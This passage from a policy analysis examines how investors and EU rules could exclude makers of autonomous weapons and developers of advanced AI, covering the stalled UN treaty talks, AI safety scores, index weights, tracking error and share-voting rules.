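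Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. On 22 October a wider coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, had called for a strict negotiating mandate. It planned for experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

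However, the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia's delegate argued at a preparatory meeting that existing law already covers these weapons and that they have humanitarian advantages, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened on the last night. By two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text no longer promised a treaty, but it still instructed the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the second phrase had been removed.

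The experts have until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument, but they have not been told to ban anything. States will decide later whether it is binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

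Counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they measure different things. Jurist cites 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, gives the campaign's worldwide figure of 130 in favour and about a dozen against. Under a consensus rule, even a large majority is not enough.

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. The UN General Assembly is one possibility, because it decides by vote. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. That vote did not authorize treaty negotiations, but the Assembly could authorize them by majority, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Governments could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the mine and cluster munition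 bans.

The United States and Russia would probably not join a treaty made this way. Their absence would not affect the EU's exclusion list, because the Commission counts only the EU member states that have joined a treaty. Neither country has joined the cluster munitions convention, and cluster munitions are on the list. A strict treaty among willing states could therefore make an EU exclusion more likely than a weak protocol that everyone accepts would.

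### The draft rules and the EU's treaty test

The EU's treaty test requires an express ban on every step from a weapon's development to its use. The December 2025 draft dealt with most of these steps, but only for systems that nobody could use lawfully. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed also banning systems that target people.

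| Act | Draft of December 2025 | Ban proposed by the ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Banned if the system cannot comply with humanitarian law, or if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as that law requires | Banned for systems that target people |
| Development | No separate ban; states must take the rules into account | Banned for systems that target people |
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | States "shall refrain" if the system cannot comply with humanitarian law | Not mentioned |

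Neither text passes the EU's test, because the draft has no express ban on development and the ICRC's clause omits manufacture, transfer and stockpiling. The draft also allows states to keep a few illegal systems for training and for developing countermeasures, but this exception alone need not be an obstacle, since the mine and cluster munition treaties contain similar ones.

The final report of September 2026 moved further from the test. Human Rights Watch found that Russia, the United States and other states had insisted on changes that removed the references to design and development. The final text also dropped a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post article. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced some of the changes at the last minute.

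A complete ban on systems that "cannot be used in compliance" with humanitarian law would still be of little use to investors. Companies are unlikely to describe their own weapons as impossible to use lawfully, and a weapon that is dangerous in a city might be lawful against warships at sea. An analyst can weigh a submunition to see whether the cluster munitions convention covers it, but would have to consider every possible use of an autonomous weapon to see whether this ban applied.

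The ICRC's clause comes closer to describing a product. It covers systems designed or used to be triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the words the Mine Ban Treaty uses to define an anti-personnel mine. An analyst could look for a weapon that recognises people as targets. But the ICRC adds "or used", which would also cover a weapon that its maker designed to attack vehicles but an army used against people.

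### What the EU would still have to do

A treaty would not change the EU's list by itself. Makers of autonomous weapons would become excluded companies only after several further steps:

1. States adopt a binding treaty that expressly bans all the listed acts for a defined type of weapon.
2. At least 14 of the 27 EU member states join it.
3. The Commission adds the weapon and the treaty to the climate benchmark regulation, and neither Parliament nor the Council objects.
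4. If the new fund rules contain their own list of weapons, lawmakers amend that list as well.

Fourteen members is a realistic number. Austria, Belgium and Ireland proposed the November negotiations, and France, Germany and Italy backed the October appeal. But a government can support talks hoping for mild limits on use and still reject a ban on manufacture. Five member states recently left the Mine Ban Treaty, which bans a much simpler weapon.

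The experts' mandate lasts until the end of 2028. The Commission's 2025 definition became binding on existing benchmarks ten months after its adoption. Even if the experts agreed on a complete ban in 2028, funds would probably not have to apply it before 2030.

The Commission could also list autonomous weapons without a treaty, but it would have to abandon the test it adopted in 2025.

The conduct exclusion in the climate benchmark rules can already apply to companies that supply autonomous weapons. If a company kept supplying autonomous drones to an army that used them to hunt civilians, an index provider could find that it had violated the UN Global Compact or the OECD Guidelines. But the provider would act only after the harm had occurred.

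### The European Defence Fund's refusal

The EU has already excluded some autonomous weapons from funding without waiting for a treaty. The European Defence Fund, which has a budget of almost €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, supports joint military research and development by companies in different member states. Its founding law, Regulation (EU) 2021/697, bars it from supporting the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against people.

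The rule covers development, so it applies before a weapon exists. It requires only that human control be possible, so a drone with an optional autonomous mode might still qualify for a grant. It concerns strikes against people, so the Fund could still support a system that shoots down missiles. The Fund may also pay for early warning systems and countermeasures against autonomous weapons.

The same law separately bars support for weapons that international law prohibits, so lawmakers needed the rule on autonomous weapons only to go further than treaties do. The rule is therefore good evidence that the EU can exclude a weapon before a treaty bans it.

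The Fund's rule is a weaker model for an investment screen. The Fund examines one project at a time, and applicants must describe the technology in detail to get the money, whereas an index provider has to judge a whole company from outside. The rule also doesn't restrict what a company does outside the funded project. A manufacturer could receive a grant for a radar while developing an autonomous weapon with its own money, and the EU would have no reason to refuse the grant.

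The rearmament package of June 2025 included changes to the Fund's law, mainly to simplify its procedures. The rule on autonomous weapons will be at greater risk when the Fund's current budget period ends in 2027, because lawmakers must then decide whether to carry it over to any successor programme.

### Screens that need no treaty

Private investors can adopt a rule like the Defence Fund's at any time. However, the main research firms, MSCI, ISS STOXX and Sustainalytics, do not yet include autonomous weapons in their controversial-weapons lists, so investors who want to exclude the makers must commission the research or do it themselves.

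Autonomous weapons currently meet neither of MSCI's two criteria for its list. But a protocol that only limited their use could meet the treaty criterion once enough countries had ratified it, as the protocol on blinding lasers did. Such an agreement in 2028 could therefore put autonomous weapons on MSCI's list but not the EU's.

MSCI could also act in response to investor demand, as it did in 2018, but there is little sign of such demand. Several large European investors have been relaxing their weapons policies since Russia invaded Ukraine, and drones are among the arms European governments most want to buy.

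Norway's wealth fund has a more open-ended test, which is whether a weapon violates humanitarian principles in normal use. The examples in its guidelines do not include autonomous weapons, so the fund's ethics council would have to show that they violate those principles. A weapon that attacks people without human approval might do so, but one that intercepts missiles over the sea would not.

The main disagreement is over whether autonomous weapons are harmful by nature. Russia's delegate argued that their advantages could reduce harm. A machine does not panic or seek revenge, and it could spare civilians if it aimed more accurately than a soldier. The ICRC replied, in effect, that accuracy is not enough. A machine must also recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people could be used without risking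 violations of the law. It sees much less risk in attacks on tanks, warships and military radars, which are always military targets.

That gives investors a workable boundary. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, drew a similar one when he called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, as Edwards reported. An investor could apply the first criterion using product descriptions, but the second would require test results that companies rarely publish.

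An investor who excludes every arms manufacturer does not need to define autonomy, because the rule already removes most makers of autonomous weapons. However, it affects returns more than a narrower exclusion would, and it misses technology companies that earn little from defence.

The campaign group PAX, which used to list producers of cluster munitions, is part of Stop Killer Robots. In *Don't be evil?* (2019), it rated 50 technology companies on whether their technology was relevant to autonomous weapons, whether they worked on relevant military projects, and whether they had promised not to contribute to such weapons. It classed 21 of them, including Amazon and Microsoft, as high concern and named seven, including Google, as examples of best practice.

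These ratings measured risk and policy. They did not establish that Amazon or Microsoft made an autonomous weapon, so an index provider could hardly use them as a list of producers. They also depended on promises that companies can withdraw. Google's good rating, for example, had relied largely on a pledge in its AI principles not to develop weapons, which it removed in February 2025.

Stop Killer Robots has put most of its recent public effort into the treaty. The earlier campaigns against mines and cluster munitions gained much of their influence over banks by naming producers and their financiers. A similar list for autonomous weapons would need a firmer test of company involvement than PAX had in 2019.

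### Telling who is involved

An analyst can identify a mine from a catalogue or a photograph, but autonomy is mostly software and may depend on how an army uses a weapon. A company could sell 1,000 drones that need an operator to approve each strike, then send out an update a year later that allows them to attack without approval. The company would then be making autonomous weapons, even though its factory, the drone and its main customers were the same as before.

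A data vendor might not notice the update for months. If the army wrote it, the vendor would also have to decide whether the manufacturer was responsible. A definition based on capability does not settle this, because it is unclear whether a drone is "capable" of attacking alone when it has the necessary cameras and processor but not the software.

Companies and governments have reasons to keep the answer secret. When the experts finished their report, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in it should require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Human Rights Watch noted that the final text no longer mentioned explainability or traceability. If states do not demand such information from manufacturers, investors are unlikely to get it.

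Supporters of a screen have several answers, the first being that analysts have never needed to inspect a weapon. Beenes and Uiterwaal accepted trade journals and government budgets as proof of cluster munitions production. Arms companies advertise autonomous functions because armies want them, and purchase contracts sometimes describe what a weapon must do. This evidence would identify companies that sell autonomy openly, but a company could avoid the screen by describing its products more cautiously in its brochures.

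The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a ban can deal with products that have lawful uses. Under it, many toxic chemicals count as weapons only if someone intends them for a prohibited purpose. But the convention also has inspectors, and its members must declare certain chemicals and factories, which helps investors who screen for chemical weapons. Investors screening for autonomous weapons would have no such help, even if the experts' instrument became binding, unless states also agreed on inspections.

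A third answer is to ask about safeguards instead of autonomy. The December 2025 draft listed measures that states should take, such as limiting a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation, ensuring that people can deactivate it in time, and preventing it from changing its mission significantly without human intervention. An investor could ask manufacturers whether their weapons have these limits and exclude those that refuse to answer. This would reward companies that keep humans in control, but the investor would mostly have to trust the companies' answers.

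Vendors can also report how sure they are of a company's involvement, as ISS STOXX does for other weapons with its red, amber and green signals. A drone maker with a confirmed autonomous product could be rated red, and one that has only the necessary hardware could be rated amber. This helps investors who can write to the amber companies and wait for a reply, but it does not help an index.

The index provider would also have to decide how far down the supply chain to go. Many companies contribute to an autonomous weapon, including camera and chip makers, cloud providers and developers of image-recognition software. Motorola faced the same difficulty when it tried to keep its electronic parts out of mines, but the suppliers now include some of the largest companies in the world. Microsoft alone has a larger weight in MSCI World than all the companies that failed MSCI's nuclear rule combined.

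For that reason, an index rule would probably cover only companies that make complete weapons, as MSCI's rule on blinding lasers does. It would exclude a firm that builds autonomous drones but not the firm that wrote their targeting software, unless it classified the software itself as a weapon.

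## Risk criteria for companies that develop advanced AI

Most companies that develop advanced AI sell chatbots, search and cloud services rather than weapons. Investors who worry about how these companies build and release AI could still borrow from the weapons cases. They could exclude companies that make a banned product or engage in a banned practice, as they do with landmine makers, or exclude companies for careless conduct, whatever those companies sell. They could also use published scores of each company's safety practices to decide for themselves what to hold.

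The share of an index that an AI-risk exclusion would remove depends heavily on the criterion. Excluding the four largest listed developers would remove more than a tenth of the MSCI World index, while excluding only those with failing safety grades would remove very little.

### Bans that a screen could borrow

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a treaty ban for civilian AI. As adopted in 2024, it prohibits eight practices, including building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet, and inferring the emotions of employees or pupils. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover.

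Investors could also apply these definitions to companies outside the EU, just as weapons screens cover producers in countries that have not joined the treaties. However, many of the prohibitions depend on how a customer uses a product. The Act forbids employers to use emotion-reading software on office staff, except for medical or safety reasons, but allows the same software in market research. A data vendor would therefore have to find out who bought the software and why.

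The prohibitions also do not address the main worry about advanced AI, because they do not stop a company from training a model that could help someone make a biological weapon or that the company cannot control. Instead, the Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Investors could use that threshold to define an advanced AI developer, but it measures only the scale of training, not how careful the company is.

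In September 2025, more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Possible examples included controlling nuclear weapons and copying itself without permission. Governments have not adopted a treaty that sets such limits.

A risk criterion for AI developers would not fit the EU's list of prohibited weapons, which refers to arms conventions. The Commission would need to add a separate AI clause to the climate benchmark rules, which it could do without a treaty, as it did when it excluded tobacco producers. The AI clause would be harder to apply. Tobacco producers are easy to identify, but an analyst could tell whether a model can copy itself only from tests that its developer ran or allowed others to run.

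### Unsafe conduct under the OECD Guidelines

A conduct exclusion needs no new law, because EU climate benchmarks and funds with ESG terms in their names must already exclude companies that violate the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Since 2023, the Guidelines have covered technology much more extensively.

The chapter on science, technology and innovation changed the most when governments updated the OECD Guidelines in June 2023, according to the OECD's *Recoding our understanding of responsible business conduct* (2023). The 2011 version recommended due diligence, meaning that companies should look for harm they might cause and act to prevent it, but exempted science and technology. The update removed this exemption. It also made explicit that companies should consider how customers use their products, including improper uses, according to UNI Global Union's *UNI summary of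 OECD Guidelines update*.

In 2026 the OECD followed with its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI. It covers companies that supply inputs for AI, invest in AI, develop AI systems or use them in any sector. A fund manager who holds shares in a developer may therefore have due diligence to do too.

The Guidelines cover potential as well as actual harm, so an index provider could find a violation before any harm occurs. It could do so, for example, if a developer found in its own tests that a new model can guide a novice through an attack on a hospital's computers, then released the model without further safeguards. If the company had tested the model, added safeguards and invited outside experts to try to break them, a violation would be hard to establish even if an attack later succeeded.

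The standard is therefore mostly about process. It does not set a level of capability at which a developer must stop, or a probability of disaster that is too high, so two careful analysts at an index provider could read the same safety report and disagree about whether the company had done enough. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, welcomed the guidance as a useful resource but expressed disappointment that the final text failed to identify the many human and environmental risks of AI.

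Several bodies could make the finding:

- The index provider can make it alone or rely on a data vendor. This is the only finding that the benchmark rules require.
- National contact points, which governments set up to promote the Guidelines, take complaints about companies and offer mediation. Some publish an opinion on whether the company followed the Guidelines, but none can impose a fine.
- The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce most of the Act's other rules.

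A finding under the AI Act would not automatically count as a violation of the conduct clause, which refers to the OECD Guidelines and the UN Global Compact, not to the Act. But it would be strong evidence of one, because the Guidelines expect companies to obey the law, and the Act's duties to test models and reduce systemic risks closely resemble due diligence. The strength of that evidence would depend on the offence, since a fine for ignoring known dangers would support exclusion far better than a fine for late paperwork.

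An official finding would also help an index provider defend itself against a company with a large legal department. However, investigations and appeals can take years, and a developer may release several new models in that time.

### Safety scores and what they cover

The most developed public score is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a voluntary survey of the companies. The scores follow the US grading system, in which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

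| Developer | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Score | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

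An index rule would need a cut-off, so a small difference in score could decide whether a company is excluded. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and xAI missed a D− by 0.05. If xAI and DeepSeek had been listed, an index that excluded companies with an F would have allowed them in the winter and excluded them in July. Funds tracking the index would then have had to sell their shares in both companies because of a change in seven people's opinions.

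The companies also change their policies. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if they approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the industry's voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. A score can reflect such a change within months, but a yes-or-no test of whether a company has a safety policy would miss it, because the company would still have one.

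Limited coverage is a bigger problem for investors. The Future of Life Institute did not grade Microsoft or Amazon, which have a larger combined weight in MSCI World than Alphabet (Google DeepMind's parent) and Meta. A fund that tracks the index could report a holdings-weighted average score of 1.79 for Alphabet and Meta, but the two companies make up less than 5 percent of the fund.

General ESG ratings cover far more companies but have usually dealt with AI under older headings, such as data privacy and product safety. A combined rating also hides a poor AI score. If AI governance counts for 5 percent of a company's rating on a ten-point scale, a fall in its AI score from 8 to 2 lowers the overall rating by only 0.3 points. A modest improvement in its carbon score could offset that, and an "ESG basics" fund that chooses companies with above-average ratings might keep the shares.

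Investors have mostly asked companies to oversee AI better instead of excluding them. In 2023 the manager of Norway's wealth fund published a view on responsible AI that called for accountable boards, transparency and sound risk management. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on social goals, has brought investors together to press technology companies to adopt ethical AI principles. Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders how to vote, added AI oversight to its guidelines for 2025. It may recommend voting against directors if poor oversight of AI has caused material harm to shareholders, but that test would not apply to a company that profited from harming others.

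The EU has no adverse-impact indicator for AI, and the European Supervisory Authorities did not propose one in their 2023 review. The Commission could add one to the new indicator lists it must write under the revised fund rules. An AI indicator in the form of indicator 14 would need a yes-or-no question with a public answer. It could measure the share of investments in advanced AI developers that have not signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. A fund that tracked MSCI World would have reported about 1.5 percent on this indicator at the end of October 2026.

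Such an indicator would also be crude. In that example, xAI would pass despite its failing grade, while Meta would fail despite scoring twice as high. Signing is a promise to follow the code, so an investor would still need to know whether the company had followed it.

### What exclusion would cost an index fund

On 30 October 2026, Microsoft made up 4.11 percent of MSCI World, Alphabet 3.28 percent, Amazon 2.60 percent and Meta 1.51 percent (MSCI, 2026). Together they made up 11.5 percent of the index, or $10.3 trillion. The companies that failed MSCI's controversial-weapons screen at the end of 2025 made up 0.44 percent.

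Tracking error is again roughly *W* × σ, the excluded weight times the volatility of the excluded companies' returns relative to the rest. With the σ of 20 percentage points a year used for the weapons example, the results are:

| Companies excluded from MSCI World | Weight | Tracking error if σ is 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial-weapons companies (end of 2025) | 0.44% | 0.09 points |
| Meta | 1.51% | 0.30 points |
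| Alphabet and Meta | 4.79% | 0.96 points |
| Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | 11.50% | 2.30 points |
| The same four and the chip maker Nvidia | 16.75% | 3.35 points |

If the yearly gaps in returns are normally distributed around zero, a fund without the four developers would trail its parent index by more than 2.3 percentage points, or $230 on a $10,000 investment, in about one year out of six.

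A σ of 20 points may be too high for four companies with businesses as varied as advertising, cloud computing and retail. But even with a σ of 10 points, the tracking error would be 1.15 points, more than eleven times the 0.10 that MSCI reports for its World index without controversial weapons.

A manager can reduce the gap by not spreading the freed money evenly over the remaining companies. *Measuring and Managing Carbon Risk in Investment Portfolios* (2020) describes how to exclude the worst companies and then choose the remaining weights that minimise tracking error. If *b* is the list of weights in the benchmark, *x* the list in the fund and Σ the matrix of covariances between the companies' returns, the manager minimises

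tracking error = √((*x* − *b*)ᵀ Σ (*x* − *b*)).

The manager would buy more of the companies whose share prices move with those of the excluded companies. If the fund excluded Microsoft and Alphabet, these would probably be other software and chip companies, many of which also depend on AI. The fund would track the index more closely but keep much of its exposure to the AI boom.

The nuclear weapons case suggests that index providers would be reluctant to exclude the four AI developers. MSCI proposed to relax its nuclear rule partly because of tracking error, although the rule removed only 1.76 percent of MSCI World. The four developers make up more than six times that share of the index.

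Excluding only the worst performers would produce a much smaller tracking error. xAI, one of the developers with an F, belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, which listed in June 2026. FTSE Russell's *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026) estimated that SpaceX would initially make up 0.08 percent of its developed-market index. Even with a σ of 50 points, which is plausible for a single volatile share, excluding SpaceX would produce a tracking error of 0.04 points, less than half that of the weapons screen.

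The estimate is low because broad indices count only shares that the public can trade. The same applied to Anthropic, which listed in November at a value of $1.5 trillion. Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) projected that only 5 to 7 percent of its shares would be publicly available at first, giving it 0.10 to 0.15 percent of a global index. If all its shares traded freely at the listing value, Anthropic would make up about 1.6 percent of MSCI World, slightly more than Meta. Excluding a developer that barely affects an index at listing can therefore have a large effect within a few years as founders and early investors sell.

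Ownership rules could extend an AI exclusion to companies that hold large stakes in AI developers. MSCI's weapons screen excludes an industrial company that owns 20 percent or more of a weapons maker. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. An AI screen that excluded OpenAI and used the same ownership rule would also have excluded Microsoft.

### Voting rights as a precedent

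Index providers have already applied a contested governance rule to their main indices. In 2017 the social media company Snap sold the public only non-voting shares. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large US investors, was among those that lobbied the index providers to bar such shares, according to Davis Polk's *S&P Dow Jones reopens its indices to companies with multiple share classes* (2023).

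S&P went further than other providers. It barred new companies with multiple share classes from the S&P 500 and related indices, even when all the classes gave investors equal votes (Simpson Thacher, *S&P Dow Jones Reverses Course on Index Eligibility*, 2023). Companies already in the indices could stay, including Alphabet and Meta, so funds did not have to sell their shares.

The ban lasted less than six years. After a consultation, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2023) made companies with multiple share classes eligible again from 17 April. Chief Investment Officer's *CII Opposes Admitting Dual-Class Stock to S&P Indexes* reported that the change opened the S&P 500 to companies like the investment firm Blackstone, and that the Council of Institutional Investors was "surprised and disappointed".

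FTSE Russell chose a milder rule, still in force, that requires at least 5 percent of a company's votes to be in public hands. The rule covers FTSE Russell's standard indices but exempts companies from emerging markets, according to its *Minimum Voting Rights Hurdle FAQ*.

In February 2026, FTSE Russell's *IPO Fast Entry Consultation* warned that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic might list with less than 5 percent of their votes in public hands, and asked whether to relax that minimum for very large companies. Too few respondents supported the change, and some considered the voting rule a strength of the indices. FTSE Russell kept the minimum but gave new companies twelve months to reach it if they fell short only because early investors were temporarily barred from selling.

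S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) refused to shorten the S&P 500's twelve-month wait for newly listed companies or to waive its profit test for very large ones. It acknowledged that keeping these rules might make the index less representative of the market. FitzGerald (2026) reported in *Anthropic Just Went Public at $1.5 Trillion* that Anthropic therefore cannot join the index before late 2027.

These decisions weaken the claim that a broad index must include every large company. In *Faster large-cap entry to the Russell*, written for FTSE Russell, Yoshimoto and McCarthy acknowledge that questions such as minimum voting rights "don't have right or wrong answers". Index providers will exclude even a trillion-dollar company if enough users want the rule. But the rules on votes, profits and waiting periods protect the investors who own the shares. An AI-risk criterion would mostly protect other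 people, and a similar difference was one reason the DAX did not adopt the weapons rule.

The precedent suggests a cheaper design. An index provider could require AI developers to publish a safety framework and allow outside testing before they join an index, while exempting existing members. Funds would not have to sell any holdings, and a company preparing to list would have a reason to comply. However, the largest developers are already members, so the rule would not apply to them. S&P's reversal also suggests that if an excluded newcomer grew large, index users would want it included.

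A voting rule is a poor substitute for an AI-risk criterion because shareholder power and safety can conflict. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing created five classes of shares, only one of them for sale. The seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the general votes through a single special share, and a separate trust elects most of the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that this structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns but also concentrates power in a small group.

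Suppose all Anthropic's other shares carry equal votes. If the public held 7 percent of these shares, it would have 7 percent of the remaining 49.9 percent of votes, or about 3.5 percent of the total. About a tenth of these shares would have to trade freely for the public to have 5 percent of all votes. Anthropic could therefore meet FTSE Russell's voting requirement while its founders kept control. A stricter rule that required equal votes would exclude Anthropic, although it had the highest safety grade of the nine developers.

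### The case for exclusion and the case against it

The financial argument for excluding a developer is strongest around the time it lists, when it usually sells new shares to raise money. Buyers will pay more if they expect index funds to buy the shares soon afterwards. Before Anthropic listed, the broker Berenberg estimated that index funds could buy more than $19 billion of its shares in the first month. The research firm Intropic estimated such purchases at 29 percent of the shares on offer, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026).

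Nasdaq has announced that Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). An index rule that took effect only after index funds had bought the shares would have lost much of its leverage. OpenAI has not yet listed (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*), so a rule adopted soon could still affect its plans.

Supporters can also argue that public pressure has worked before governments acted, as it did with Motorola and landmines. Several leading developers have weakened their own safety pledges, so investors may have reason to set conditions that a company cannot rewrite itself.

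But landmines brought Motorola little income, while AI is central to the plans of Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. None of them would abandon it to satisfy an index provider. A condition they could meet, such as independent testing before release, is more likely to change their behaviour than a demand to stop. It would also leave investors free to own companies whose AI they consider useful, a concern that hardly arises with cluster munitions.

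Excluding all developers would remove even that incentive, because Anthropic and xAI would both be excluded whatever their safety grades, and neither could return by improving. Such a screen makes sense for investors who believe nobody should build advanced AI yet. For other investors, comparing developers fits the aim better.

The usual objection to exclusion is that investors who sell lose their influence. In its 2019 advice on climate benchmarks, the EU's expert group used this argument against excluding fossil-fuel companies. The argument applies to Microsoft and Amazon, where ordinary shareholders have most of the votes. It is weaker at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, and at Anthropic. Nearly half of Alphabet's weight in MSCI World consists of class C shares, which carry no votes, though their owners can still write to the company.

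Selling may also transfer shares to investors who care less about safety. If a pension fund sells Meta because of a poor safety grade, the buyer is unlikely to ask Meta to improve it. The sale puts pressure on Meta only if so many investors sell that the share price falls, or if the reason for selling attracts publicity.

Exclusions from share indices largely don't affect unlisted developers such as OpenAI, which gets its money from private investors, business partners and lenders. An exclusion that applied only to listed companies could also give developers a reason to stay private. The EU's fund categories apply to private holdings, so a sustainable fund that invested in an unlisted developer would have to check the developer's conduct. But private equity funds sold only to professional investors may opt out of those categories, and they are among the most likely to finance such a company.
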